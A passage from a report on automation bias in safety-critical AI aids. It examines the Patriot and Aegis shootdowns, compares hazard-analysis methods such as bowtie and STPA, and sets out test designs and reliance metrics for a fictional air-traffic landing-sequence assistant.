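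The crew also had little evidence against the system's classification. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. Nobody had loaded the codes for an IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's own IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that might not trigger a cockpit warning. The airmen had procedures for flying without IFF but didn't know they needed them.

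Hawley attributes the shootdowns to automation bias, among other causes. That reasonably describes the Army's culture, but it fits the decision of the crew that shot down the Tornado less well, because they had little evidence besides the machine's output. The Army had left them with almost no option but to trust it. A test at one console with a working data link would not have revealed this.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, also found that Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks, whereas in Iraq there were about 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. If the system wrongly classified only one flight in 10,000 as a missile, then over 41,000 flights it would report about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones. Nearly a third of the reported missiles would be friendly aircraft. A test in which most targets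 are enemies would hide this problem and reward crews for firing quickly.

Hawley reports that operational tests had shown the Army that Patriot could misclassify targets, but the crews' training did not cover this. The Army assumed that operators would compensate for such errors but never tested that assumption.

#### What is disputed

Official accounts differ on the cause of the Tornado's loss. Central Command emphasised the aircraft's IFF failure and found no negligence by the Patriot crew, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board counted the IFF fault as one contributory factor, alongside Patriot's classification criteria, rules and training. The British board's explanation is more useful for preventing another accident, because IFF equipment will sometimes fail. The Defense Science Board warned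 that the data were often insufficient to establish exactly what went wrong in the 2003 incidents.

The accounts also disagree about how long the crew had to decide. The British board says about a minute, while Hawley says less than ten seconds. The difference matters because a crew might be able to make a radio call in a minute, but hardly in ten seconds. The board's figure seems more reliable because it investigated this flight in detail and had witness statements, but a test should cover both times.

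It is also unclear how much the crews decided. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default, yet Kahn and colleagues say that in some of the incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the target. An investigation by the Texas television station CBS-11 News (2004) put more emphasis on the machine, reporting evidence that friendly aircraft had appeared on Patriot radars as incoming threats. Both explanations can be true, since a crew can approve the machine's false classification.

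### Aegis and Iran Air Flight 655

The US Navy's Aegis system does much the same job on warships as Patriot does on land, and can also fire without human action. But the Navy relies more on people. Several qualified sailors help identify a radar track, and their training material includes warnings that parts of the system can fail.

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes used its Aegis combat system to shoot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian patrol boats at the time. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew* reports on the official investigation, led by Rear Admiral Fogarty. The airliner was flying slowly and climbing in a civilian air corridor, but the crew misread the Aegis data and concluded that it was descending at the speed of a fighter, possibly to attack. The captain ordered the launch of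 two missiles.

Kahn and colleagues treat the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 as a case of bias against automation, since the ship's Aegis system had the correct data. But Fogarty's report suggested that stress, "task fixation and unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role. That sounds more like a crew misreading data because it expected an attack, a form of confirmation bias, than a crew distrusting the system. Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655* adds that another US ship, the Sides, judged the same aircraft non-hostile seconds before the launch.

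Aegis tracked the airliner correctly, but its design may also have contributed to the error by making the data easy to misread. *The Vicennes incident* examines whether the crew confused the airliner with another aircraft because of a mix-up in the numbers that the computers had assigned to the two aircraft. Someone who looked up the wrong number could have read the other aircraft's altitude correctly and still reported a false descent. The US defence secretary said the investigation would lead to changes in the displays, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

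An operator at a single console with one target might have read the altitude easily. To reproduce the conditions on the Vincennes, a test would need a whole crew exchanging reports during a simulated fight, with several aircraft on the display.

### What the comparison supports

The two cases show that similar machines can fail in different ways under different organisations. They can't establish which organisation's approach is safer, because the shootdowns happened 15 years apart in different circumstances, and two accidents are too few to give an error rate.

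The evidence for the Navy's scepticism is also weaker than it looks. The training manual that Kahn and colleagues quote dates from 1991, three years after the shootdown. According to the manual, IFF equipment may malfunction and sailors should get aircraft to look at the contact, but if time is short and the correct reply doesn't come, they should assume that the contact is an enemy. A sailor who followed that advice could have fired on the Tornado too.

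The Navy's approach has not prevented later accidents either. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US F/A-18 over the Red Sea. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes the shootdown to many problems, some of them systemic.

After the Iraq war, the Army tested new Patriot software together with a coordination centre modelled on those of the Navy's Aegis ships. The centre was meant to give decision-makers a better picture of the airspace. Hawley reports that mistaken attacks on friendly aircraft were still all too frequent in the test. The crews had not been adequately trained, so the test does not show how well the arrangement could have worked with competent operators.

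## Finding over-reliance hazards before testing

An acceptance test can cover only a limited number of situations, so an assessor has to choose them in advance. If nobody thinks to include a pilot reporting a fuel shortage by radio, the landing-sequence assistant may pass its test without anyone learning whether controllers still listen for such calls. A hazard analysis can find these situations on paper, while the design is still easy to change.

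Ordinary hazard analyses can overlook automation bias because they rely on the operator to catch errors. The SafeTeam Consortium's *Bow-Tie Analysis and Alternative Risk Assessment Frameworks* (2025), from a European research project on digital assistants in aviation, reports that risk assessments currently treat a human as the primary safety barrier. An analysis of over-reliance has to identify what could defeat that barrier. Five published methods can help, and the broader ones can be used to decide where to apply the more detailed ones.

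### Factors at three levels

The broadest method is a framework that Kahn and colleagues published through Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which sorts the causes of automation bias into three levels: the user, the technical design and the organisation. Kahn and colleagues illustrate the framework with case studies but don't set out a procedure. An assessor can still apply it by collecting information about each level and looking for mismatches, such as a gap between what users expect of a system and what it can do. This produces a list of factors that make automation bias more likely, grouped by who could change them.

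At the user level, the assessor looks at people's knowledge, experience, and confidence in themselves and in the system. Kahn and colleagues cite a study in which drivers who started with a more capable automated system tended to carry that level of trust over to other, possibly less capable systems. A controller who transfers from an airport with a better landing assistant may do the same.

The technical level covers how the system can fail and how it presents information. Small details can matter a lot. Kahn and colleagues trace a false alert of an incoming ballistic missile in Hawaii to a badly designed interface whose drop-down menus did not clearly distinguish the options. This was a human slip that did not involve automation bias, so applying the framework will also reveal other kinds of hazards.

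Organisational factors include written guidance, purchasing rules, audits, incentives, stated priorities and informal norms. If an airport rewards controllers for reducing delays, they may hesitate to reject the assistant's sequences, even when the manual tells them to check every one. An analyst who studied only the assistant and its display would miss this hazard.

Kahn and colleagues deliberately leave out task factors such as time limits, difficulty, workload and stress. This is a serious gap for an assessor, because the best-supported risk condition, monitoring a reliable system while doing other work, is a task factor. An assessor who uses the framework should add the task as a fourth level.

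The factors are also too general to test directly. A tester who knows only that "trainees may trust the assistant too much" can't tell which error to plant or what evidence the trainees should have noticed. The case studies, which include Tesla's Autopilot and the Patriot shootdowns, explain accidents that had already happened. Sorting the causes of a known accident into three levels is much easier than picking out the dangerous factors beforehand.

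### Microsoft's questions for product teams

Microsoft's 2025 *Overreliance on AI Risk Identification and Mitigation Framework* gives more specific instructions. It is for teams that build generative AI products whose output draws on a reliable source, such as a database or web search results. The landing-sequence assistant is a different kind of system, but most of the framework's questions still apply.

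The team first establishes what kinds of mistakes the AI can make, how often they occur and how hard they are for users to detect. It can do this by systematically measuring the system's output, red teaming (deliberately trying to make the system fail) and collecting user feedback. Next, the team considers what would happen if users accepted those mistakes, and how the consequences differ between uses and between low and high stakes. Finally, it considers which groups of users are most at risk. Microsoft lists low AI literacy, a lack of expertise, unfamiliarity with the task and high overall trust in AI as factors that increase the risk.

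The output is a written assessment of the risk and its impact. Microsoft suggests that teams also imagine the news headline if users over-relied on the product. Its example is a company that loses millions after relying on faulty data from an AI product. For the assistant, the headline might be about an airliner that nearly ran out of fuel because the computer kept it waiting.

The question about detection is especially useful because an error rate counts the errors people notice together with those they miss. Every controller will notice if the assistant shows a blank screen, but few may notice a plausible sequence with one wrong aircraft type, and that error could be more dangerous even if it is a hundred times rarer. Microsoft also warns that rare mistakes may be harder to detect.

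In the second half of the framework, the team designs remedies to give users a realistic idea of what the system can do, show them when to verify its output and make verifying easier. The team must then check that the remedies work, for instance with usability tests that measure accuracy and time on the task. Microsoft insists on this step because many remedies can backfire. Even incorrect explanations can increase trust, and the mere presence of sources can make users trust an answer more.

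The framework has a solid basis in research, but it includes no test of its predictions. Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu (2024), in *Appropriate reliance on Generative AI*, reviewed about 50 papers on what affects over-reliance and which remedies help. Vorvoreanu, Passi and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering appropriate reliance on GenAI*, derived the three goals from barriers they had observed in several studies, and say the framework follows the process they used on various products. The framework's predictions could still be wrong, and testing them would require comparing the teams' risk ratings with how often users later accepted mistakes.

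It also has some weaknesses. Microsoft defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect or incomplete output, so a team could easily overlook errors that occur when the system produces no output. The questions deal with individual users and barely touch on crews, shift changes or an employer's rules. Microsoft also recommends surveys for assessing user characteristics, but in the West Point experiment, people's trust in AI did not predict whether they accepted wrong advice. A survey can help a team learn how familiar users are with a task, but the team shouldn't use it to conclude that those users won't over-rely on the system.

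### Tracing exchanges between operator and machine

Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, offer a more detailed method. "Left shifting" means moving work to an earlier point on a project's timeline, in this case the study of how a person and an AI system can fail together. The method has five steps:

1. Draw a diagram of the activity, with one lane for each person or system.
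2. Mark every point at which the human and the machine exchange something.
3. Apply a general list of failure modes, the ways in which something can go wrong, to each exchange.
4. Rewrite each general failure in terms of the particular system.
5. Trace each failure upstream to its causes and downstream to its effects.

The diagram gives the human and the machine each a cycle of four stages: observing, orienting (making sense of the observations), deciding and acting. Military writers call this cycle an OODA loop. The two loops may run at very different speeds. An arrow from one loop to the other marks an exchange of information, and it always ends at an "observe" stage because the receiver has to take the information in before using it. The paired loops come from LaMonica and colleagues (2022), and Larwood and colleagues added the list of failure modes and the steps around it.

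For the third step, they suggest looking at each exchange through several "lenses", or sets of questions. The human intent lens asks whether the person means to use the output as the designer intended, and sorts departures from this into misuse, abuse and disuse. The machine behavior lens covers six properties of the output, each of which could cause trouble for the landing-sequence assistant:

- **Accuracy** is the probability of an acceptable output. The assistant might do well overall but badly with light aircraft.
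- **Bias** is a persistent pattern in the unacceptable outputs. The assistant might always leave too small a gap behind one type of heavy aircraft.
- **Variability** is how much the output differs when the input is the same. Two controllers with identical traffic might get different sequences.
- **Stability** concerns the effect of small changes in the input. A slight shift in the wind might reshuffle the whole queue.
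- **Uncertainty** concerns how the system handles and reports confidence. The assistant might treat a guessed aircraft type as a known one.
- **Robustness** concerns performance near or just outside the conditions that the system was designed for. The assistant might propose a poor sequence when a storm diverts a dozen aircraft to the airport at once.

The analysis requires a description of the task and some knowledge of how the system behaves. It produces a table of failures for each exchange, tracing each failure from its causes to its effects.

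#### An incomprehensible landing sequence

Larwood and colleagues' worked example resembles the landing-sequence assistant, a fictional AI that recommends changes to an airport's runway schedule. They based the example on a real incident in December 2023. An aircraft had declared a fuel emergency, and the controller, dealing with a complex situation and a high workload, missed an opportunity to land it earlier.

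In the example, an aircraft requests an unplanned landing. The controller and the assistant each assess the traffic and work out where to insert the aircraft in the sequence. The assistant then displays its recommendation, and the controller reads it and decides whether to accept it or use their own plan. The exchange to examine runs from the assistant's "decide" stage to the controller's "observe" stage. Larwood and colleagues list three ways this exchange can fail: the recommendation changes too often, the controller cannot understand it, or the controller takes too long to understand it.

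Suppose the controller cannot understand it. Ten aircraft are now in the queue, including the new one, and the assistant has rearranged all of them without giving a reason. If it had only inserted the new aircraft into the existing order, the controller would have had two new gaps to check, one in front of the aircraft and one behind. Now there could be nine. If checking each gap takes five seconds, checking them all takes 45 seconds. If the controller has to give the next instruction within 30 seconds, there is time for only six. A controller who works as fast as possible will then miss a single unsafe gap a third of the time, assuming it is equally likely to be anywhere in the queue. (These figures are invented, but an assessor could measure the real ones.)

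One possible result is misuse, where the controller runs short of time and accepts the sequence without understanding it. Accepting it is a commission error if the sequence contains an unsafe gap that the flight data would have revealed. A design that allows 30 seconds for checks that take 45 is hazardous whether or not the controller is biased.

The other possible result is disuse. After several incomprehensible recommendations, the controller may conclude that the assistant isn't useful and stop trying to understand it. Later, the assistant correctly recommends moving an aircraft with little fuel to the front of the queue, but the controller doesn't read the recommendation. The aircraft stays at the back, much as it would if the controller had trusted the assistant and the assistant had given no alert. An assessor who looked only for over-reliance would miss this hazard. The same controller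 might also both underuse and over-rely on the assistant, ignoring it on a quiet day and accepting whatever it proposes when there is no time to make another plan.

Even a controller who does neither may lose planning time while puzzling over a recommendation. Larwood and colleagues point out that a recommendation the operator can't understand in time cancels the benefit of having the AI.

#### Upstream causes

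Larwood and colleagues give two possible causes for the incomprehensible recommendation. The assistant may lack robustness, so that its performance declines when the data lie at the edge of the conditions it was designed for. Or it may lack stability, so that small changes in the input keep altering the sequence and the controller is still working out one version when the next appears.

The first cause is particularly worrying because it can make a recommendation both wrong and hard to check. The storm that causes the assistant's error also brings more aircraft, more radio calls and less time to check the recommendation. A test would miss this combination if it introduced an obvious error in light traffic and then a correct but complicated sequence in heavy traffic.

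Each cause needs a different remedy. To improve robustness, the designers could make the assistant warn the controller when conditions approach its limits, or design it for a wider range of conditions than they expect. Larwood and colleagues admit that these limits can be difficult to detect and that confirming them is an open research problem.

A system with hysteresis is more stable because it doesn't change its output until the input has changed by more than a set margin. For example, an assistant that puts aircraft in order might keep the current order unless a new one would save at least a minute. The designers would need to exempt emergencies, though, or the assistant might keep an order that leaves an aircraft short of fuel.

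Larwood and colleagues suggest addressing misuse and disuse through training, attention to workplace culture, output that is easier to understand, and monitoring for unusual patterns of acceptance. For example, a controller who accepts every sequence within two seconds is probably not checking them. But a high acceptance rate alone is weak evidence of misuse if nearly all of the sequences are good.

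#### Weaknesses of the method

Because the arrows stand for messages, an analyst can easily overlook a message that never arrives. To find omission errors, the analyst should go through every arrow from the machine to the human and ask what the operator would do if that message didn't arrive. The diagram also shows only one task at one time, so it doesn't reveal that a controller checks less after a year of good recommendations. Larwood and colleagues mention time-dependency as a possible further lens but don't develop it.

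Another problem is that the human intent lens concerns what people mean to do. A controller who opens the flight data but fails to take in the aircraft type would therefore count as using the assistant properly. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* calls this lapse "looking-but-not-seeing".

Larwood and colleagues present their example as an illustration. They give no fixed procedure for the final tracing step because that step depends on the system. Nobody has shown that two teams using the method would find the same hazards, or that the hazards they found would be the ones that later caused errors.

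### Bowties and safety barriers

The tracing method shows how a controller might come to accept a bad sequence. A bowtie analysis is more useful for identifying what could then prevent an accident.

A bowtie diagram has a top event at its centre, which is the loss of control over a hazard. On the left, the analyst lists threats that could cause the event, and on the right, its possible consequences. The analyst then adds barriers along the connecting lines, with measures to prevent the event on the left and measures to avoid or reduce harm on the right. For each barrier, the analyst also identifies escalation factors, which are circumstances that could make it fail, and ways to control them. The analyst draws on knowledge of past failures and existing safeguards, and the finished diagram shows the barriers and their weaknesses.

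Abdelwanis, Alarafati and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the risks of automation bias in healthcare artificial intelligence applications*, reviewed the literature and used a bowtie to examine the causes and consequences of automation bias in AI systems that support clinical decisions. To prevent the bias, they propose measures developers can take while designing the AI model, along with strategies to limit the harm once the system is in use. They conclude that technical improvements are not enough without regulation and cooperation between developers and healthcare staff. They also propose that future research evaluate how well these measures work, so their diagram is a set of reasonable suggestions that still need testing.

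An assessor of a particular system should probably choose a more concrete top event than automation bias, because it is often debatable whether a controller was biased, but anyone can see whether an unsafe sequence went into effect. For the assistant, the top event could be the controller instructing a light aircraft to follow too closely behind a heavy one.

The threats on the left would include a wrong aircraft type in the assistant's data and a recommendation that the controller can't understand. One barrier could be a program that compares each aircraft type with the flight plan before the assistant makes a proposal. Another is the controller's own check. The escalation factors for that check are the conditions and habits that lead people to over-rely on automation, such as heavy traffic, a second screen that is awkward to read, or months without an error.

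On the right side of the bowtie, the consequences range from a rough landing to a crash. A colleague might notice the small gap, a separate warning system might sound an alarm, or the pilot might break off the landing. The tracing method would cover these barriers only if the analyst extended the diagram, while a bowtie requires the analyst to look for them.

The diagram can also reveal barriers that share a weakness. If the warning system takes aircraft types from the same database as the assistant, a wrong type there will lead both to calculate the same wrong gap, and no warning will sound. A controller may then take the silence as confirmation. Because these seemingly separate barriers would fail together, the assessor has good reason to test the controller with both of them wrong.

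#### When one barrier weakens another

Automation bias poses a particular problem for bowties because adding a barrier can weaken an existing one. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes decision support as an additional layer of defence that can weaken or even replace the clinician's own search for errors. An analyst who draws the assistant's fuel alert and the controller's attention to the radio as two barriers should therefore also show that the alert could weaken the controller's attention.

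According to *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, measures against automation bias have so far had little success, including training about the bias, prompts to verify and letting people experience the automation's failures. An analyst can still include such measures on the left side, but shouldn't rely heavily on them until a test has shown that they work with the system in question.

The SafeTeam Consortium concluded that bowties are not appropriate for assessing higher levels of automation. In September 2024, 21 of its members spent two days with the UK Civil Aviation Authority trying out the method on AI systems for aviation. They found it good at showing simple chains of cause and effect, but poor at representing systems that learn and how people and machines affect each other. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) also argues that bowties and other traditional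 tools rest on incomplete assumptions about what causes accidents.

These criticisms come from discussion and theory, since neither source tested whether analysts using bowties missed hazards that others found. The Civil Aviation Authority's experts have not formally endorsed the SafeTeam recommendations. The criticisms are fair for the feedback between trust and checking, which a left-to-right diagram represents badly. They matter less for identifying what will stop an accident once the operator has accepted an error, which is the question a bowtie handles best.

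### False beliefs and System-Theoretic Process Analysis

Both the tracing method and the bowtie can end with the finding that the controller didn't check. Unlike them, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method, requires the analyst to ask why not checking seemed reasonable to the controller. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains the method at length.

STPA treats safety as a problem of control. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) divides it into four steps. Analysts define the losses they want to prevent, diagram who or what controls each process, identify control actions that would be unsafe, and work out scenarios in which those actions could occur. Each controller, whether a person or a computer, uses feedback to form beliefs about the process and chooses actions based on those beliefs. An accident can therefore happen even when every component works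 as designed, if one of those beliefs is false.

In a simplified accident example from Thomas's *STPA intro* (2020), a pilot raises the aircraft's nose at low speed. This is dangerous, but it makes sense to a pilot who believes the engines are increasing thrust.

For the landing-sequence assistant, the unsafe action might be telling a light aircraft to follow too closely behind a heavy one. The analyst completes the sentence "The controller incorrectly believes that ...", perhaps with "the assistant took this aircraft type from the flight plan", and then looks for the source of that belief. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) lists the usual sources, including missing, delayed or unclear feedback, a wrong understanding of how the system behaves, and errors in procedures or documents. Here, the display may show known and guessed aircraft types in the same way.

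STPA also covers actions that a controller fails to take, so it is good at finding omission errors. Suppose the controller does not move an aircraft forward after its pilot reports a fuel shortage. The controller may have wrongly believed that the assistant raises an alert for every fuel emergency, when it does so only for aircraft that transmit their fuel level digitally. The obvious remedy is to show which aircraft the alert covers. Testers also know to include an aircraft that the alert doesn't cover.

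*Engineering for Humans* (France and Thomas, 2017) extends STPA to analyze why unsafe behavior may seem appropriate to people working with automation, and demonstrates the extension on the pilots' control of Air France Flight 447 during the stall. France's MIT thesis, also titled *Engineering for humans*, uses the extension to compare how several designs would affect an operator's behavior. A buyer could compare two versions of a display in the same way before paying to test either.

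STPA fills only part of the gap, because some operators skip a check without holding any false belief. A controller may know that the assistant is wrong once in 1,000 sequences and correctly conclude that checking the next one will almost certainly find nothing. The analyst therefore has to consider how people choose between tasks as well as what they believe.

### How well the methods work

There is hardly any evidence on whether these methods predict over-reliance. The closest is *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods in Human Factors* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, 2022), which tested how well STPA and two other whole-system methods identify risks in general. The study measured whether analysts got the same results when they repeated an analysis and how well the results matched a reference standard. STPA identified the most risks, but all three methods were only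 weakly to moderately reliable and valid, with no statistically significant differences between them.

Pooling several people's analyses may help. Dallat and Salmon studied another of the three methods in *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*. Individual participants did poorly, but the results improved significantly when the researchers pooled their analyses. Some of the supposed false alarms may also have been real risks missing from the reference list. An assessor should therefore have several people, including at least one who does the job every day, analyse the system separately and then combine their lists. This works better than relying on one expert or starting with a group discussion, where the first idea influences the rest.

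Pooling makes the list longer, and a longer list will match more of the real hazards partly by chance. That is acceptable when the next step is a test, because testing a harmless scenario takes only some time. It would be a bigger problem if the list were the final assessment. Salmon, in *Methodological issues in systems Human Factors and Ergonomics*, notes that the field lacks methods that can predict behavior, as well as evidence of reliability and validity.

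| Method | What it catches | What it misses | Evidence that it predicts over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three levels (Kahn and colleagues) | Causes in users' expectations, the design, and an organisation's rules and incentives | Workload, time pressure and other task factors; specific errors to test | None; it explains past accidents |
| Questions for product teams (Microsoft) | Mistakes that are hard to notice, user groups at risk, and remedies that backfire | Missing alerts, crews and organisational pressure | No comparison of ratings with later behavior, though it draws on user research |
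| Tracing exchanges (Larwood and colleagues) | Failures in each message, and the paths from them to both misuse and disuse | Gradual changes, unintended lapses, and missing messages unless the analyst asks about them | None; one fictional example |
| Bowtie (Abdelwanis and colleagues) | Absent or weak barriers, and chances to recover after an error | Feedback between trust and checking, and the operator's reasons | None; its measures still need quantitative evaluation |
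| STPA (Leveson and Thomas) | False beliefs, poor feedback and actions that nobody takes | Operators who skip checks despite correct beliefs | Weak to moderate validity for risks in general; no test for over-reliance |

Assessors don't need to apply all five methods in full. For the landing-sequence assistant, they could sensibly use the three levels and Microsoft's questions to gather facts, then trace the exchanges and ask about false beliefs for the most dangerous ones. A bowtie is useful for any error that could kill someone, because the employer needs to know what happens if the controller misses it.

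### Scenarios to carry into testing

The analysis should produce a list of scenarios that a tester can run. Each scenario needs to specify the traffic and workload, what the system does, what other evidence the operator has and where it is, which check the operator should make and by when, and what could happen if they don't. A general concern such as "controllers may become complacent" needs to be turned into a specific scenario before it goes on the list.

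For the assistant, the list might begin as follows:

| Situation | Evidence available to the controller | Unsafe response |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant has the wrong type for a light aircraft and places it too close behind a heavy one | The correct type, in the flight data on a second screen | Accepts the sequence |
| A pilot reports a fuel shortage by radio, and the assistant gives no alert | The radio call | Leaves the aircraft at the back of the queue |
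| During a storm, the assistant rearranges the whole queue and creates one unsafe gap | Radar and flight data, with more gaps to check than time allows | Accepts the sequence without understanding it |
| During a storm, the assistant rearranges the whole queue correctly to bring an emergency aircraft forward | Radar, flight data and the pilot's call, which all support the change | Ignores the recommendation and leaves the aircraft waiting |
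| Small changes in the wind make the sequence change every few seconds | The current version on the display | Gives instructions from an earlier version |
| A controller starts a shift with a queue that a colleague has approved, and one aircraft type is wrong | The correct type in the flight data | Assumes that the colleague checked it |

Testers need both storm scenarios, because a controller who rejects every complicated sequence would pass the one with the unsafe gap but fail the one where the assistant is right.

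Controllers who help to write the list shouldn't take part in the test, because they would know which errors to expect. The assessor should keep the original list and compare it after the test with the mistakes that operators made. If they made serious mistakes that no one had predicted, the assessor should look for similar hazards before approving the system.

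## Measuring automation bias in a test

An assessor can list dangerous situations, but measuring how often controllers would make mistakes in them requires a test. The assessor has to watch people work with the landing-sequence assistant when it is wrong and compare them with people working without it. There is no standard way to do this. The National Academies found in 2022 that practical methods for assessing how AI systems bias human performance were still needed.

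### Building the test

The participants should be a representative group of the controllers who would use the assistant, including trainees if they will use it. *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018) argues that experiments on human-machine teams need actual operators or close surrogates, because no theory exists to guide the design of how people and autonomous systems work together. Published research is a poor substitute for such experiments. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of whether people rely on AI advice when they should, of which 20 used lay people or online workers and seven used a simulated AI.

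The workload should also match the job, with the usual traffic, radio calls and other duties. ARLIS's *Should you Rely on That AI?*, a workshop report from a security research laboratory at the University of Maryland, suggests using field exercises, wargames and simulation to match a test to real use. Tests under controlled conditions can be very misleading. The National Academies describe an AI system for detecting diabetic eye disease that was about as accurate as specialists in such tests but proved unusable in clinics in Thailand.

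Next, the tester chooses the seeded errors from the hazard analysis. They should include both wrong recommendations and missing alerts, and the evidence that reveals each error should be where the operator would find it at work. Mistakes that the assistant made in trials are better than invented ones, because real mistakes tend to occur in cases that people also find hard. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions on subjects such as skin cancer, deepfakes and fake reviews. When the AI was wrong and one person working alone disagreed with it, a second person working alone was right only 47 percent of the time. When the AI was right and the first person was wrong, the second was right 71 percent of the time.

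The tester also needs the ground truth, meaning the correct answer for each case. A landing queue may have several safe orders, so a controller who departs from the best one hasn't necessarily made a mistake. Experienced controllers who won't take part in the test should decide beforehand which gaps between aircraft are unsafe and how soon a controller must respond to an emergency. If they can't agree on a case, the tester should leave it out.

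Finally, a comparison group handles the same cases without the assistant, using controllers' current tools. The tester can assign controllers to the two groups at random. Alternatively, every controller can do half the cases with the assistant and half without, with the halves swapped for every second controller. This needs fewer people, because it compares each controller's performance with and without the assistant. The order of the two conditions should also vary, so that practice or tiredness doesn't affect one more than the other.

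### Calculating the error rates

Four figures describe most of what the assessor needs to know:

- The **wrong-advice acceptance rate** is the number of wrong recommendations that operators follow, divided by the number they receive.
- The **omission rate** is the number of events that operators miss when the system gives no alert, divided by the number of such events that needed action.
- The **correct-advice rejection rate** is the number of correct recommendations that operators reject, divided by the number they receive.
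- The **excess error** is the error rate with wrong advice minus the error rate of people who handle the same cases without the system.

Suppose controllers create an unsafe gap in 40 percent of the cases in which the assistant recommends one, and the comparison group creates one in 15 percent of the same cases. The excess error is 25 percentage points. If the comparison group's error rate were 38 percent, the excess would be only 2 points, and the main problem would be that the cases are too hard with or without the assistant.

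The 40 percent error rate still matters, because an unsafe gap is equally dangerous whatever caused it. The error rate may differ from the rate at which controllers accept wrong advice. Suppose controllers follow the bad sequence in 36 percent of cases, and in another 4 percent they reject it but create a different unsafe gap. The acceptance rate is then 36 percent and the error rate is 40 percent.

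The excess error is less precise than it looks, because it combines the uncertainty of two measurements. With 100 independent cases in each group, an excess error of 25 points has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 13 to 37 points.

The same subtraction works for omissions. It gives an excess of about 38 points for the events that the aid failed to announce in Skitka's flight experiment.

When a controller rejects correct advice, the tester should also record what happened next. Replacing a good sequence with another good one may cause a delay of a few seconds, while ignoring a correct fuel alert could cause a crash.

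### Recording a first judgement

In the most common design, participants give an answer, see the advice and then give a final answer. Raees and Papangelis found this design in 20 of their 22 studies. Four studies, including some of those 20, showed the advice from the start. The West Point experiment also recorded a first answer.

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) explains that a participant's first answer, given before seeing the advice, distinguishes cases that look the same from the final answer alone. A participant whose final answer agrees with correct advice may have recognised that the advice was right or may have held the same opinion already. One who agrees with wrong advice may have been persuaded by it or may have been wrong from the start.

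But asking for a first answer makes the controller study the traffic, which can hide weak automation bias, the failure to look at the evidence. People may also be reluctant to change an answer they have already given.

Experiments disagree on how much it matters whether people first make a judgement before or after seeing the advice. The order made a difference in the study by Agudo and colleagues, but hardly any in the one by Pesapane and colleagues. The main test should therefore show the advice when the real system would show it, and use the comparison group to calculate the excess error. A smaller test that records people's judgements before they see the advice can then help explain the errors.

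### Measures of appropriate reliance

Reliance is appropriate when people follow advice that is right and reject advice that is wrong. Schemmer and colleagues measure it with two ratios, both of which need a first answer. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers cases in which the person was wrong at first and the advice was right:

RAIR = wrong first answers corrected after correct advice ÷ all wrong first answers followed by correct advice

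Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers cases in which the person was right at first and the advice was wrong:

RSR = correct first answers kept after wrong advice ÷ all correct first answers followed by wrong advice

Someone who always knew whether to trust their own answer or the AI's advice would score 100 percent on both ratios. Schemmer and colleagues measured the ratios in 200 online participants, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. When the AI gave no explanations, RAIR was 29.6 percent and RSR was 71.9 percent. Participants ignored most of the advice that could have corrected them, but also gave up 28 percent of their correct answers when the advice was wrong. Only about 55 percent of their first answers were correct, barely better than guessing, so these results are weak evidence about skilled operators.

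Schemmer and colleagues exclude from both ratios every case in which the person and the AI agreed at first, because there is no objective way to tell whom the person relied on. This makes sense for studying persuasion, but it can hide danger. Suppose the assistant proposes 100 unsafe sequences. Controllers initially judge 60 of them correctly and make the same mistake as the assistant on the other 40. If they then keep 45 of their 60 correct judgements and correct none of the 40 mistakes, 55 unsafe sequences go into effect even though RSR is a respectable 75 percent.

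Raees and Papangelis describe an older approach that would count all 55 as over-reliance, because it uses only the advice and the final answer. This count exaggerates the assistant's influence but is the right number for estimating harm, so an assessor who reports RSR should also report the wrong-advice acceptance rate.

Combining all the results into one score hides even more. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 points for one form of advice and 3.8 for another. But participants overrode wrong advice 40.0 percent of the time without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The higher overall rate is therefore not evidence that explanations helped people catch errors.

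RAIR and RSR can also move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations with examples led to a higher RAIR than explanations that only pointed out features of the case, but to a lower RSR than no explanation. A supplier who quoted only the RAIR could present such explanations as an improvement.

### Signal detection

Signal detection theory describes how well people can tell a real signal from noise. Berger and colleagues apply it to advice by treating correct advice as the signal. The hit rate is the share of correct advice that people follow, and the false alarm rate is the share of wrong advice they follow. They count only cases in which the person initially disagreed with the AI.

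Two numbers summarise these rates. Discrimination, written *d′*, measures how well people distinguish correct advice from wrong advice. Response bias, written *c*, measures their general tendency to accept or reject advice, whatever its quality. The standard formulas are

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false alarm rate)]

where *z* converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve. A *d′* of zero means that people can't tell good advice from bad. A positive *c* means that they tend to reject advice, and a negative *c* that they tend to accept it.

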